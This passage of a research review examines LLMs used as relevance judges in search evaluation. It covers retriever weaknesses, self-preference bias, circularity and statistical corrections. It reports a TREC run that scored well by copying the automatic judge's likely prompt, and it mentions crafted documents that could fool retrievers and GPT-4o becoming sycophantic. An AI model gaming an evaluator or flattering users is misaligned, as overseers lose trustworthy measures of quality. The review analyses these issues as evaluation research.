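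Llama got much of its recall by extracting a lot of text. With one set of examples, it extracted more than half of the article in 81% of cases on the first collection. Extracting every article in full would give a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of text that was relevant, so the precision figures mean little without that share. A second group of human assessors would not have highlighted exactly the same text either, and little is known about how well INEX's assessors agreed.

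Precision was lowest where only a small part of a long article was relevant. Random highlighting would produce the same trend, because its precision also falls when there is less relevant text to hit, so the trend is not strong evidence of the needle-in-a-haystack difficulty the paper describes. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4.1-mini sometimes replied that a relevant article contained no relevant information. On the first collection, it did this for 19, 173 or 340 of the 4,858 articles, depending on which examples were in the prompt.

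These results show how well a model can find evidence when asked for it, but not whether it used that evidence to choose its label. Researchers could test this by deleting the extracted text from the article and asking the model for a new label. If the model still called the article relevant, the extract was probably not the reason for the first label.

### The same kinds of test on embedding models

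Embedding models also misjudge edited documents. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents from Wikipedia text, using 250 queries for each test. One query asks for the sister city of the Italian town Leonessa. The first document opens with the sentence that names the sister city, and the second opens with a different sentence about Leonessa. The Dragon models, the best of those tested, were the most likely to score the document with the answer higher. Contriever, a model trained without labelled queries, tended to score the document without the answer higher.

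In four other tests, both documents contained the answer:

| What differed | Document with the higher score |
|---|---|
| Position of the answer | The one with the answer at the start |
| Spelling of a name | The one that spells it as in the query, such as "Seyhun" instead of "Seyhoun" |
| Length | The one with only the answering sentence, without the text that followed |
| Repetition | The one that repeats the name in the query more often |

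Fayyaz and colleagues then combined these features. For example, for a query about the publisher of the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeats the game's name and adds only that it got mixed reviews. The other names the publisher, but in the middle of text about a Nigerian town. Even the best models gave the higher score to the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Ordinary collections contain few documents like these, but somebody trying to manipulate a search engine could easily write them.

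The results of the separate tests are t-statistics, which measure how consistently one document scored higher but not by how much. A tiny difference that appears for nearly every query gives a large t-statistic but might rarely change a ranking. The models also used dot products instead of cosines, so vector length can affect their scores.

A preference for short documents isn't always a mistake either, because TREC's scale also puts a passage dedicated to the answer above one that hides it among other material. The embedding models' preference roughly follows that rule, while the small LLM judges gave lower grades to shortened passages. But the edits differed, since Fayyaz and colleagues removed surrounding text and Gemini condensed the whole passage.

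### Negation

Negation is a harder test, because one word can reverse a document's meaning while barely changing its vocabulary. *NevIR* (2023) uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random ranking would get credit 25% of the time.

Embedding models did worse than random because they tend to rank the same passage first for both queries, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it gets both queries right. Suppose one passage says that a breed of goldfish can survive the winter outdoors and the other says it cannot. Their embeddings are nearly identical, so whichever is slightly closer to the general topic is likely to come first for both queries. The model then gets one query right and one wrong. A model that did this for every pair would score 0%, even though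 half of its individual choices were correct.

In 2023, models that read the query and document together did only slightly better than random. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests and added newer models. Embedding models such as GritLM had improved, but language models that reorder a list of documents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, did best. They showed gains of about 20% over earlier approaches but still did worse than people.

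The language models received both documents at once and could compare them to find the one difference, so these results may overstate how well a judge that grades each document separately would handle negation.

Training on examples of negation helps, but the improvement may be narrow. Van den Elsen and colleagues also used ExcluIR, a dataset of queries that exclude something, such as a search for flowers other than tulips that grow in the Netherlands. Training on one dataset did not reliably improve results on the other, except for a model that processes the query and document together.

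### Reasoning and higher grades

The insertion tests show that some models overrate irrelevant text, but not that every high grade is a mistake. Benescu and de Jong argue that the human assessors are often the ones at fault.

Their second experiment had GPT-5.1 grade the 9,260 passages from TREC 2019 with reasoning on and off. The human grades averaged 0.79, while GPT-5.1's averaged 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. In 94 cases, GPT-5.1 with reasoning gave a 3 to a passage that the assessor had given a 0, about twice as many as without reasoning. Benescu and de Jong examined these cases and decided that the model was wrong in five of them and the assessor in the other 89.

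Benescu and de Jong conclude that human assessors, like embedding models, overlook passages that answer a query without resembling it. Parry and colleagues' relabelling moved nine passages from 0 to 3, which suggests that some of TREC's zeros are wrong. But 89 out of 94 is a much stronger claim, and Benescu and de Jong's own examples don't fully support it.

### The published examples

Benescu and de Jong print excerpts from eleven of the 89 cases, each for a different query. The last column is an assessment of those excerpts under TREC's definitions:

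| Query | Content of the excerpt | Was the human 0 wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| difference between a mcdouble and a double cheeseburger | One slice of cheese instead of two | Yes |
| difference between rn and bsn | Graduates have a BSN, but must pass state boards to become an RN | Yes |
| cost of interior concrete flooring | Polished concrete costs from £20 to £150 per square metre | Yes |
| is cdg airport in main paris | It is near Roissy, 25 km from Paris | Yes |
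| causes of left ventricular hypertrophy | High blood pressure can thicken the heart's wall | Yes, though a 3 is generous |
| definition declaratory judgment | A correct definition that doesn't name the term | Debatable |
| exons definition biology | A correct definition that doesn't name the term | Debatable |
| axon terminals or synaptic knob definition | A description that stops just before the name | Debatable |
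| do goldfish grow | "Average ones" are four to six inches long and can reach seven | Debatable |
| example of monotonic function | A percentage that grew "monotonically" from one election to the next | Probably not |
| how long is life cycle of flea | Adults live 7 to 10 days and lay eggs on moist soil or in cracks | No |

The flea passage is almost certainly about a different insect. Fleas lay their eggs on the animals they feed on, while fungus gnats, a common houseplant pest, typically lay theirs in damp soil. So the assessor's 0 was right, and both GPT-5.1 and the researchers were wrong. The election passage describes something that kept rising, but someone searching for an example of a monotonic function most likely wants one from mathematics.

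The four debatable cases raise the old question of whether a passage has to name its subject. Benescu and de Jong told the model in their prompt to ignore outside knowledge, but recognising an unnamed exon or axon terminal requires outside knowledge. Guessing the subject is also risky. Elsewhere in the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B gives a passage about the growth of dolphin fish a score of 2 for the query *do goldfish grow*. If that passage hadn't named the fish, a reader could easily have thought it was about goldfish.

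The assessor was therefore clearly wrong in five of the eleven cases, and in nine if passages don't need to name their subject. Even then, the model was wrong in the other two. If that rate is typical, the model was wrong in about 16 of the 89 cases, in addition to the five that Benescu and de Jong concede. Eleven examples are too few for a good estimate, but they make it hard to believe that the model was wrong only five times in total.

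Two of the five conceded errors also resemble the failures in the insertion tests. For the query *lps laws definition*, GPT-5.1 graded two passages about lipopolysaccharides, bacterial molecules that are abbreviated as LPS but have nothing to do with laws. It gave both passages a 1 without reasoning and a 3 with it, so reasoning made these grades worse.

Benescu and de Jong also report that the 94 passages had an average cosine similarity to their queries of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for passages that both the assessors and the model considered relevant. They take the lower figure as a sign that the assessors missed relevant passages that didn't resemble the query. But irrelevant passages also tend to have low cosines, so we would expect a lower average even if the assessors had been right about all 94.

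### How much of the gap the 94 cases explain

If all 89 claimed human errors are real and each 0 should have been a 3, correcting them would raise the average human grade by 0.03 (89 × 3 / 9,260), from 0.79 to 0.82. GPT-5.1's average with reasoning is 1.23, so more than nine tenths of the gap would remain.

In many of the other disagreements, the assessor graded the passage 0 and the model graded it 1. Benescu and de Jong didn't check these. The model may have taken the definitions literally. A 0 is for a passage that has little or nothing to do with the query, but search systems had already selected most of these passages for their connection to it. An assessor who takes 0 to mean "useless to the searcher" would grade many of them lower than a model that follows the wording.

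If that is the explanation, neither side is factually wrong, and the practical effect depends on how researchers use the grades. A 0 and a 1 are treated the same when only grades of 2 and 3 count as relevant, but the difference between them still affects nDCG.

### What would settle the dispute

Benescu and de Jong judged the 94 passages themselves rather than having independent assessors relabel them. They knew which grade came from the model, and they had already proposed that the assessors were missing relevant passages. They also didn't examine the passages that people graded 3 and the model graded 0, which could have revealed errors by the model or cases where people graded too generously.

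They recommend a new round of labelling in which trained annotators compare the two grades, possibly while seeing the model's reasoning. A fluent argument for one grade could easily sway an annotator, so it would be better to collect the annotator's grade before showing the reasoning.

A fair test would sample passages from every combination of human and model grade, including those where the two agree. There are 16 combinations, so 50 passages from each would come to at most 800. Several assessors would grade them without knowing the earlier grades, using a written description of what the searcher wanted and a rule for passages that don't name their subject. They would also need access to the original web page, which would have settled the flea case. Weighting the results by how common each combination is would give an estimate of how much of the gap comes from human errors and how much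 from the model's.

The insertion tests offer a cheaper check that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Researchers could add either an answer or a repetition of the query to irrelevant passages, then have GPT-5.1 or a newer model grade them with and without reasoning. If reasoning raises the grades only for passages containing an answer, it helps the model recognise relevance. If it also raises the grades for passages that just repeat the query, at least some of the increase is overrating.

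## What happens when judges grade systems built with the same models

A developer who finds that a language model grades passages well may then use it to choose the search results too. If the same model also grades those results, a high score may only mean that its grades match its earlier choices, a problem researchers call circularity.

### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, gives the general argument against such evaluations. He works at NIST, though the article gives his own views. The argument has five steps:

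1. A search system predicts which documents are relevant.
2. An assessor also makes a prediction, namely that the document would be useful for a report that nobody will actually write.
3. An evaluation declares one set of predictions to be true and scores the other against it.
4. The labels themselves, turned into a ranking, would get a perfect score. Any system that disagrees with them loses marks, even where the system is right.
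5. If a language model produces the labels, developers will use the same model in their systems. No system can score higher than the model does, and a better model that comes out later will look worse.

Suppose an LLM judge gives the forum post about goldfish a 3 and the pond passage a 2, when the right grades are 1 and 3. It correctly gives the tomato passage a 0.

| Ranking | nDCG with the judge's grades | nDCG with the right grades |
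|---|---|---|
| Forum post, pond passage, tomato passage | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pond passage, forum post, tomato passage | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The second system is perfect, but it loses to a system that copies the judge's mistake.

Losing marks doesn't always mean losing to a worse system, though. Suppose a judge gives the right yes-or-no label to 80% of documents, and the first three systems below make errors that are unrelated to the judge's:

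| System | Correct | Agrees with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 80% |
| Strong system | 90% | 74% |
| Weak system | 75% | 65% |
| The judge used as a system | 80% | 100% |
| The judge with 5% of its labels flipped at random | 77% | 95% |

The judge ranks the first three systems correctly, although the gaps between them shrink. The last two beat the perfect system because they share the judge's errors. The ceiling therefore does limited harm to a ranking when the systems are unlike the judge, but a lot when some of them resemble it. Soboroff predicts that new models will look worse than old ones. This holds if the old model was the judge, but a better model whose errors are unrelated to the judge's would still beat most of its predecessors.

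Soboroff accepts that human labels also limit the performance an evaluation can measure. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* reports a likely example. Rank1, a family of models that reason before they score a passage, did worse than the older RankLLaMA models when evaluated with TREC's 2019 labels. But only 81 to 85% of the passages in Rank1's top ten had a human label, compared with 96 to 98% for RankLLaMA. Since an unlabelled passage counts as irrelevant, Rank1 may have scored lower because it found good passages that no assessor had seen. The practical difference is that a search engine can run an LLM judge on every query but can't employ a human assessor to answer them all.

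A 2001 experiment shows how far this can go. Soboroff and two colleagues picked documents at random from TREC's pools and labelled them relevant. With these labels, the best systems scored like the worst ones. Aslam and Savell later explained that the random labels favoured documents that many systems had returned, so the evaluation rewarded systems for returning the same documents as the others. The best systems did badly because they found documents that the others missed.

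Soboroff makes an exception for judges that have information the systems lack. In a 2007 study, Büttcher and colleagues trained a classifier on human labels for the same queries and used it to label more documents. The systems under test had no access to those labels, so the classifier could predict relevance better than any of them.

### Runs built from an LLM judge's labels

Clarke and Dietz report that a team from Waterloo tried to exploit the automatic labels in TREC's 2024 evaluation. For a run called uwc1, the team pooled the top 20 results of 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them, then compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. The team ranked the passages first by the pairwise results, then by the grades, then by a combination of the original rankings. The run came 5th with UMBRELA's automatic labels and 28th with human labels.

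The team did this without the official prompt, by running a prompt from an earlier study on the same model that UMBRELA used. Keeping a judge's prompt secret is therefore weak protection if participants can guess the model.

A second run, uwc2, used a similar prompt more conventionally, to reorder the results of the organisers' baseline system. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA's labels and from 9th to 4th with human labels, so the new order was also better by human judgement. Two runs on 27 queries are too few to explain exactly why one gain was real and the other mostly wasn't, but no one could have distinguished the two from the automatic ranking alone.

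Clarke and Dietz then simulated a TREC in which every participant used UMBRELA to rerank passages. They reordered each submitted run by UMBRELA's official labels, left tied passages in their original order, and scored the results with both those labels and human labels. The reordering consistently improved the runs' scores under human labels. However, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels.

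The agreement between the two rankings of systems also fell:

| Systems compared, best by human labels | Tau for the original runs | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The tau of −0.40 is weak evidence because it comes from only five systems, which make ten pairs. Seven of those pairs were in opposite orders, and a random ordering would produce a tau that low or lower about 24% of the time. The fall from 0.85 to 0.63 is better evidence because it comes from far more pairs, although circularity may not explain all of it. Giving every system the same final stage also makes their results more alike, which would lower tau even between two groups of human assessors.

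A developer who saw the inflated score of 0.96 would conclude that the search was almost solved, while human assessors would still find plenty wrong with it. The simulation is an extreme case because it uses the same labels it is scored with. But anyone could have run UMBRELA on their own results before submitting them, and honest developers have a good reason to do so, because the results also improve under human labels.

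### Do LLM judges favour LLM rankers?

A judge might also favour systems that use a different language model from its own, if language models tend to make similar mistakes. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* on TREC's 2019 and 2020 passages. Several language models reordered the top 100 results of a BM25 search, and Gemini models graded the output with UMBRELA's prompt. For comparison, the researchers sorted the same results by their human grades to make "oracle" rankings, then worsened these in controlled steps by swapping good passages with bad ones.

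These are some of the nDCG@10 scores for 2019:

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5, a trained ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |
| Oracle with the first and last passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | +0.033 |

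Both of these oracles beat the rankers based on language models when scored with human labels, but lose to them when scored with Gemini's. The paper calls this a clear and substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers.

However, the comparison is also circular. The oracle ranks passages by the assessors' grades, so it is bound to do well when the same assessors' labels score it. A second group of people would also have marked it down, probably by a lot, given how little the academics who relabelled these passages agreed with the original grades. The reversal could mean that Gemini makes the same mistakes as the rankers, or that both recognise relevant passages that the assessors missed.

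BM25 is a fairer comparison because it was not built from the labels. Its score rose about as much as the LLM rankers' scores, so these figures show little sign of favouritism. But a lenient judge tends to raise weak systems' scores most, which could hide a small bias towards the strong ones.

There is also weak evidence that Gemini judges favor Gemini-based rankers. With human labels, the ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash did not score significantly differently from the same method run on the older FLAN-UL2. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the Gemini ranker scored significantly higher in both years, by 0.019 and 0.016. These differences are far smaller than the gap between the oracles and the rankers, but about the size of those between good systems in practice.

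*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* turned eight rankers into judges and had each one grade all eight, along with BM25. Each judge tended to score its own ranking highest, followed by those of closely related rankers. A judge's preference for its own ranking is almost inevitable, because if a ranker's score also decides which passages count as relevant, all the "relevant" passages are already at the top of its list.

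Judges based on monoT5 and RankLLaMA, two families that don't write out reasoning, rated each other's rankings well above those of Rank1, and sometimes put Rank1 close to BM25. Rank1 may deserve some of these low ratings, since it also scored lower with human labels, but those labels probably underrated it. UMBRELA estimated BM25's quality quite accurately, while the monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges overestimated it.

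### Self-preference in graded answers

Most research on whether models favour their own output concerns written answers rather than search results. A model that reorders web pages hasn't written any of them, so a judge can favour its choice of pages but not its writing style. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model also writes the answer, so preferences for its style and for its choice of pages can both affect the evaluation.

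In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models preferred their own news summaries, and linked this to the models' ability to recognise them. But a model that scores its own answers highly may simply write better answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two explanations using human scores as a measure of quality. In simplified form, their model is:

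judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the answer is the judge's own) + f (if it comes from a related model)

Here a measures how generously the judge scores in general, and b measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25. The judge would then give an answer that people scored 0.5 a score of 0.40 if another model wrote it, and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

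Nine models each answered 596 prompts and graded the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they were about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

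Human scores are an imperfect control. If they don't reflect some real differences in quality, the formula counts those differences as bias, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge. Their three annotators gave identical scores 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use a different control. They measure how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is the worse of two, then replace it with another model's answer that was also worse. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, it is bad at judging hard questions rather than biased towards itself.

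On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, but some judges still had a substantial bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

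Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news summary experiments from 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick their own inferior summaries than those of other models. This reversal depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior, but it makes the original finding look weak.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that a judge can easily seem to favour its own model family when that family's answers are simply better. They tested four families of open models, and no judge graded its own answers. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others suggested a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When they instead compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges both had a bias of 7.6 points, and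 the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

One possible cause is familiarity. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, with each token getting roughly twice the probability on average. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that familiarity isn't the whole explanation, because even among the most predictable outputs, judges still favoured their own on a coding benchmark, though hardly at all on a health one.

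Newer models have the problem too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias is how much higher a judge ranked its own answer than the other seven judges ranked the same answer:

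| Judge | Places gained by its own answer | Own answer beats a rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |
| Average of all eight judges | 1.22 | |

Opus almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually ranked that answer first too, so most of its wins reflect an answer the whole panel liked. The Qwen judges rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but they still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Removing the grading criteria left the average at 1.26 places. Showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, which suggests that they were responding to something in the text rather than to the author's name.

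GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answer three places higher than the other seven judges do. A bias shared by all eight judges seems a much more likely explanation than all eight being unusually good at spotting the merits of their own answers. The paper came out before doctors had finished their own blind review, so the judges' rankings could not yet be compared with the doctors' full results.

### Machine-written documents

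A search engine's documents may also be written by a language model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* tested whether this affects relevance grades. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 4,000 passages, with equal numbers from each human grade, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewritten passages didn't get higher grades, and if anything, slightly more of them got low ones. Replacing the passages in the oracle rankings with their rewritten versions changed nDCG from 0.883 to 0.868 on the 2019 data and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the 2020 data. Neither difference was significant.

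This is decent evidence against a general preference for machine-written text in relevance judging, though it covers only one pair of models. That conclusion depends on the assumption that rewriting left the passages' relevance unchanged. Human assessors had confirmed this for an earlier study that used the same method, but not for these passages. If Gemini dropped details that answered the query, the loss could have cancelled out a preference for its style.

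Embedding models may behave differently. The paper cites a study by Dai and colleagues, which found that neural retrieval models prefer machine-written text. One suggested reason is that retrieval models and text generators have similar designs and training. The DeepMind researchers looked for the same preference in RankT5. Rewriting hardly changed the scores of most passages, and the few scores that changed more rose about as often as they fell.

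However, RankT5 reads the query and passage together, so this result doesn't contradict Dai and colleagues' finding for models that embed them separately. A direct test would have people confirm that both versions are equally relevant to a query, then compare each version's cosine similarity with that query. The outcome matters even if LLM judges are neutral, because embeddings often determine which pages the judge sees.

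### Will systems and judges adapt to each other?

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) argues that circularity will spread without anyone trying to cheat. Researchers first find that an LLM judge agrees well with people about existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems because it improves them. The new systems share the judge's errors, which the old ones mostly did not, so the earlier agreement is no longer evidence of how well the judge works. Systems increasingly score well because they resemble the judge, and companies may adopt worse systems as a result.

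Dietz is unconvinced by the usual safeguards, such as a panel of several judges or varied prompts, because a developer can copy them as easily as a single judge. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, adds that models from different families still learn from much of the same text. Human judgment is the exception, because developers can't build a person into the system in the same way.

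Clarke and Dietz showed with human labels that the judge improves systems, and they simulated what happens when every system adopts it. The claim that ordinary systems will drift this way is still a forecast, because neither the simulation nor a run designed to exploit the judge shows that they already have. Repeating TREC's comparison of human and automatic labels each year would show whether agreement is falling.

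The claim that developers can copy any safeguard also seems too strong, because they can't copy information they don't have, such as a searcher's private note about which pages would count as relevant. Dietz partly accepts this, since one of her conditions for a trustworthy judge is that people supply material a language model couldn't guess from the query. She also warns that such material is getting harder to produce as models improve.

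Thomas and colleagues reply to the earlier papers by Soboroff and by Clarke and Dietz. They agree that retrieval and evaluation are the same task, and that an evaluation is only useful if it is closer than the system to what searchers want. In the past, evaluators ensured this by using more resources than the system. A search engine has to answer a few keywords in under a second, whereas an evaluation can take days and use people and full descriptions of what the searcher needs.

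They reject a ban on LLM judges as a "false solution". It is unclear where such a ban would stop, because the same overlap in expertise occurs without a language model when one doctor helps to sort the documents and an equally qualified doctor grades them. A ban also wouldn't establish whether the human labels are good, and disagreement between human and automatic labels doesn't by itself show that the automatic ones are worse.

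They offer two alternatives. One is to take speed and cost into account, since a judge too slow or expensive to run on every search can still stay ahead of the systems it grades. This protection weakens as models get faster and cheaper. The other is to accept that systems will eventually reach the top score. That solves the problem if the measure matches what searchers want. Otherwise, researchers should build a better measure, which will lower scores and give developers a new target.

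That is a good response when a measure's scores have saturated, as when one gave twelve systems more than 0.95, but it works less well as an early warning. The run uwc1 ranked 23 places higher than it did under human judgments, even though scores had not saturated. Detecting that error required labels from outside the loop. Dietz largely agrees with Thomas and colleagues on the need for such labels, but they differ more on how to use them. Dietz wants people to recheck the judge in every round of evaluation, while Thomas and colleagues see labels from real searchers as a way to find out which judge, human or machine, deserves more trust.

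## Checking and correcting machine judgments with human labels

Human labels can reveal errors that a search system shares with the machine judge. They are expensive, but a few hundred are often enough to test whether the judge's scores reflect relevance and to correct an average over thousands of machine labels.

### Testing validity

Thomas and colleagues set out a series of tests in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*. They start with a definition of what the score should measure, clear enough for another researcher to apply consistently. They find it easiest to begin with examples of bad results. For the query *do goldfish grow*, the forum post would be one such example. The definition should also settle how to judge a passage that calls the goldfish "it".

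The table applies their main tests to an LLM judge and to a cosine cutoff:

| Test | LLM judge | Cosine cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | Put the definition and borderline cases in the prompt | Write down which grades the cutoff should separate |
| Reliability | Repeat the run, reword the prompt, resample the queries | Reword the queries, choose the cutoff again on other queries, enlarge the collection |
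| Related measures | Compare the labels with clicks or another model's labels | Compare the accepted documents with clicks or an LLM judge's labels |
| Gold labels | Count the errors at each grade | Count the errors on each side of the cutoff, by type of query |
| Controlled degradation | Check that grades fall when results get worse | Check that worse results fall below the cutoff |

Repeating the calculation is a useful test for an LLM judge but nearly useless for cosine similarity, which hardly changes between runs. The cosine cutoff is more sensitive to the sample of queries used to set it. If one sample suggests 0.62 and another suggests 0.74, the choice of sample will determine whether many documents count as relevant. The level of averaging can matter too. Thomas and colleagues found that results of Bing experiments differed by 20% depending on whether they averaged by interaction,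 session or person.

Agreement with a related measure is weak evidence that a score is valid. An LLM judge and a cosine cutoff, for example, could agree only because both favour pages that repeat the query. Gold labels are better evidence, but only for the people, queries and documents they cover. Labels close to the cutoff help most in choosing it, but a sample made up mostly of them will overstate the error rate unless the researcher reweights the results.

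Even genuine labels from real users can measure the wrong thing. Thomas and colleagues cite GPT-4o, which became sycophantic after OpenAI gave too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up ratings. Users can like an answer that is bad for them. Thomas and colleagues recommend using several measures with different flaws, because an improvement on most of them is more likely to be real.

### When a model and an assessor disagree

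Most published studies compare a model's judgments with those of hired assessors, and when the two disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. Thomas and colleagues therefore argue that critics of LLM judges have to show that the models are wrong more often than the people they would replace, which requires testing both against gold labels.

Suppose a model and an assessor give yes-or-no labels to 100 documents and disagree on 25. Exactly one of them is right about each of those 25. If the searcher sides with the model on 15 and with the assessor on 10, the model is five percentage points more accurate. The other 75 documents don't affect this difference, because the model and the assessor gave them the same labels. So the searcher needs to label only the disputed documents to show which is more accurate, although this won't show how often both are wrong. A split of 15 to 10 could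 easily be luck, so a real test would need more documents.

Microsoft's case for using GPT-4 at Bing rests on comparing both the model and human assessors with gold labels. Without gold labels, the claim that a model is as good as the assessors is harder to support.

### Making results worse on purpose

A team without gold labels can still build pairs of results in which one is clearly better. It can do this by deliberately damaging a search engine, which is easier than reliably improving one. Thomas and colleagues have degraded spelling correction, synonym handling and click data in web search to see whether relevance labels reflected the damage. In systems that write answers, they removed sources and changed the style of the text.

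For the goldfish query, a tester could replace the pond passage with something worse. Using the cosines from the earlier example (0.70 for the pond passage, 0.60 for the forum post and 0.10 for the tomato passage), the results would be:

| Passage returned | Correct grade | Cutoff of 0.50 | Cutoff of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond passage | 3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Forum post | 1 | Accepts | Rejects |
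| Tomato passage | 0 | Rejects | Rejects |

Only the higher cutoff detects the milder damage in this example, but it may reject good answers to other queries, because the cosine similarities of relevant documents vary from query to query. An LLM judge passes if its grade falls with each replacement.

The tester can also vary how many results to replace. Replacing one, three and then five of the top ten shows whether a score falls steadily or only once the search has become very bad. Thomas and colleagues summarise such tests with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good result scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. They also report the average gap between the two scores as a measure of sensitivity.

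The constructed pairs are not quite gold labels, because people can disagree about relevance. They also cover only the faults that somebody thought of, so a judge could detect every off-topic page and still accept a fluent passage with the wrong answer.

A model judge can also rank orderings correctly but greatly overstate their scores. In *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.*, Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) used FLAN-UL2 to label TREC passages. A random ordering of the candidates had a DCG@10 of 3.16 with human labels and 6.86 with the model's labels. BM25's ordering scored 8.25 with human labels and 12.93 with the model's.

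### Correcting for known error rates

The simplest correction estimates what share of documents is relevant. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of relevant documents it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of irrelevant documents it rejects. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the documents a judge accepts are a mixture of correct acceptances and false alarms:

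accepted share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of relevant documents, rejects 70% of irrelevant ones and accepts half of all documents. The true share of relevant documents is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2/0.6, or one third. For example, if 100 of 300 documents are relevant, the judge accepts 90 of the relevant ones and 60 of the 200 irrelevant ones, which makes 150, or half.

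Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show that the direction of the bias depends on the true share. This judge overestimates any share below 75% and underestimates any share above it. Most pools of search results contain far more irrelevant than relevant documents, so overestimates are the usual problem.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. On 164 pairs with human labels, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers computed intervals by resampling the papers and the error rates 10,000 times and repeating the correction each time. The method assumes that the error rates from those 164 pairs hold for all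 65,704.

That assumption matters most when relevant documents are rare. At the error rates estimated earlier for GPT-4 on TREC's Robust collection, GPT-4 would accept about 14% of the labelled documents, and the formula would estimate from this that about 6% are relevant. If GPT-4's true rate of accepting irrelevant documents were 12% instead of 10%, the same 14% would give an estimate of about 3%.

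The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, which approaches zero as the judge approaches guessing. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.2, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of two percentage points in the accepted share becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate.

A researcher can in principle measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for other systems, but only if the rates are the same for all of them. Systems that use the judge to choose their results violate this condition, because they return the documents that the judge wrongly accepts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that lets the error rates differ between groups of outputs. Each group then needs human labels, or at least a defensible guess at its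 error rates.

The uncertainty in the corrected share has three sources, which Lee and colleagues combine as follows:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here a is the share of the n machine-labelled documents that were accepted, t is the corrected share, s is the sensitivity, and c is the specificity. The numbers of documents that people labelled relevant and irrelevant are m₁ and m₀. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate, with small adjustments for small samples. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected share almost never did.

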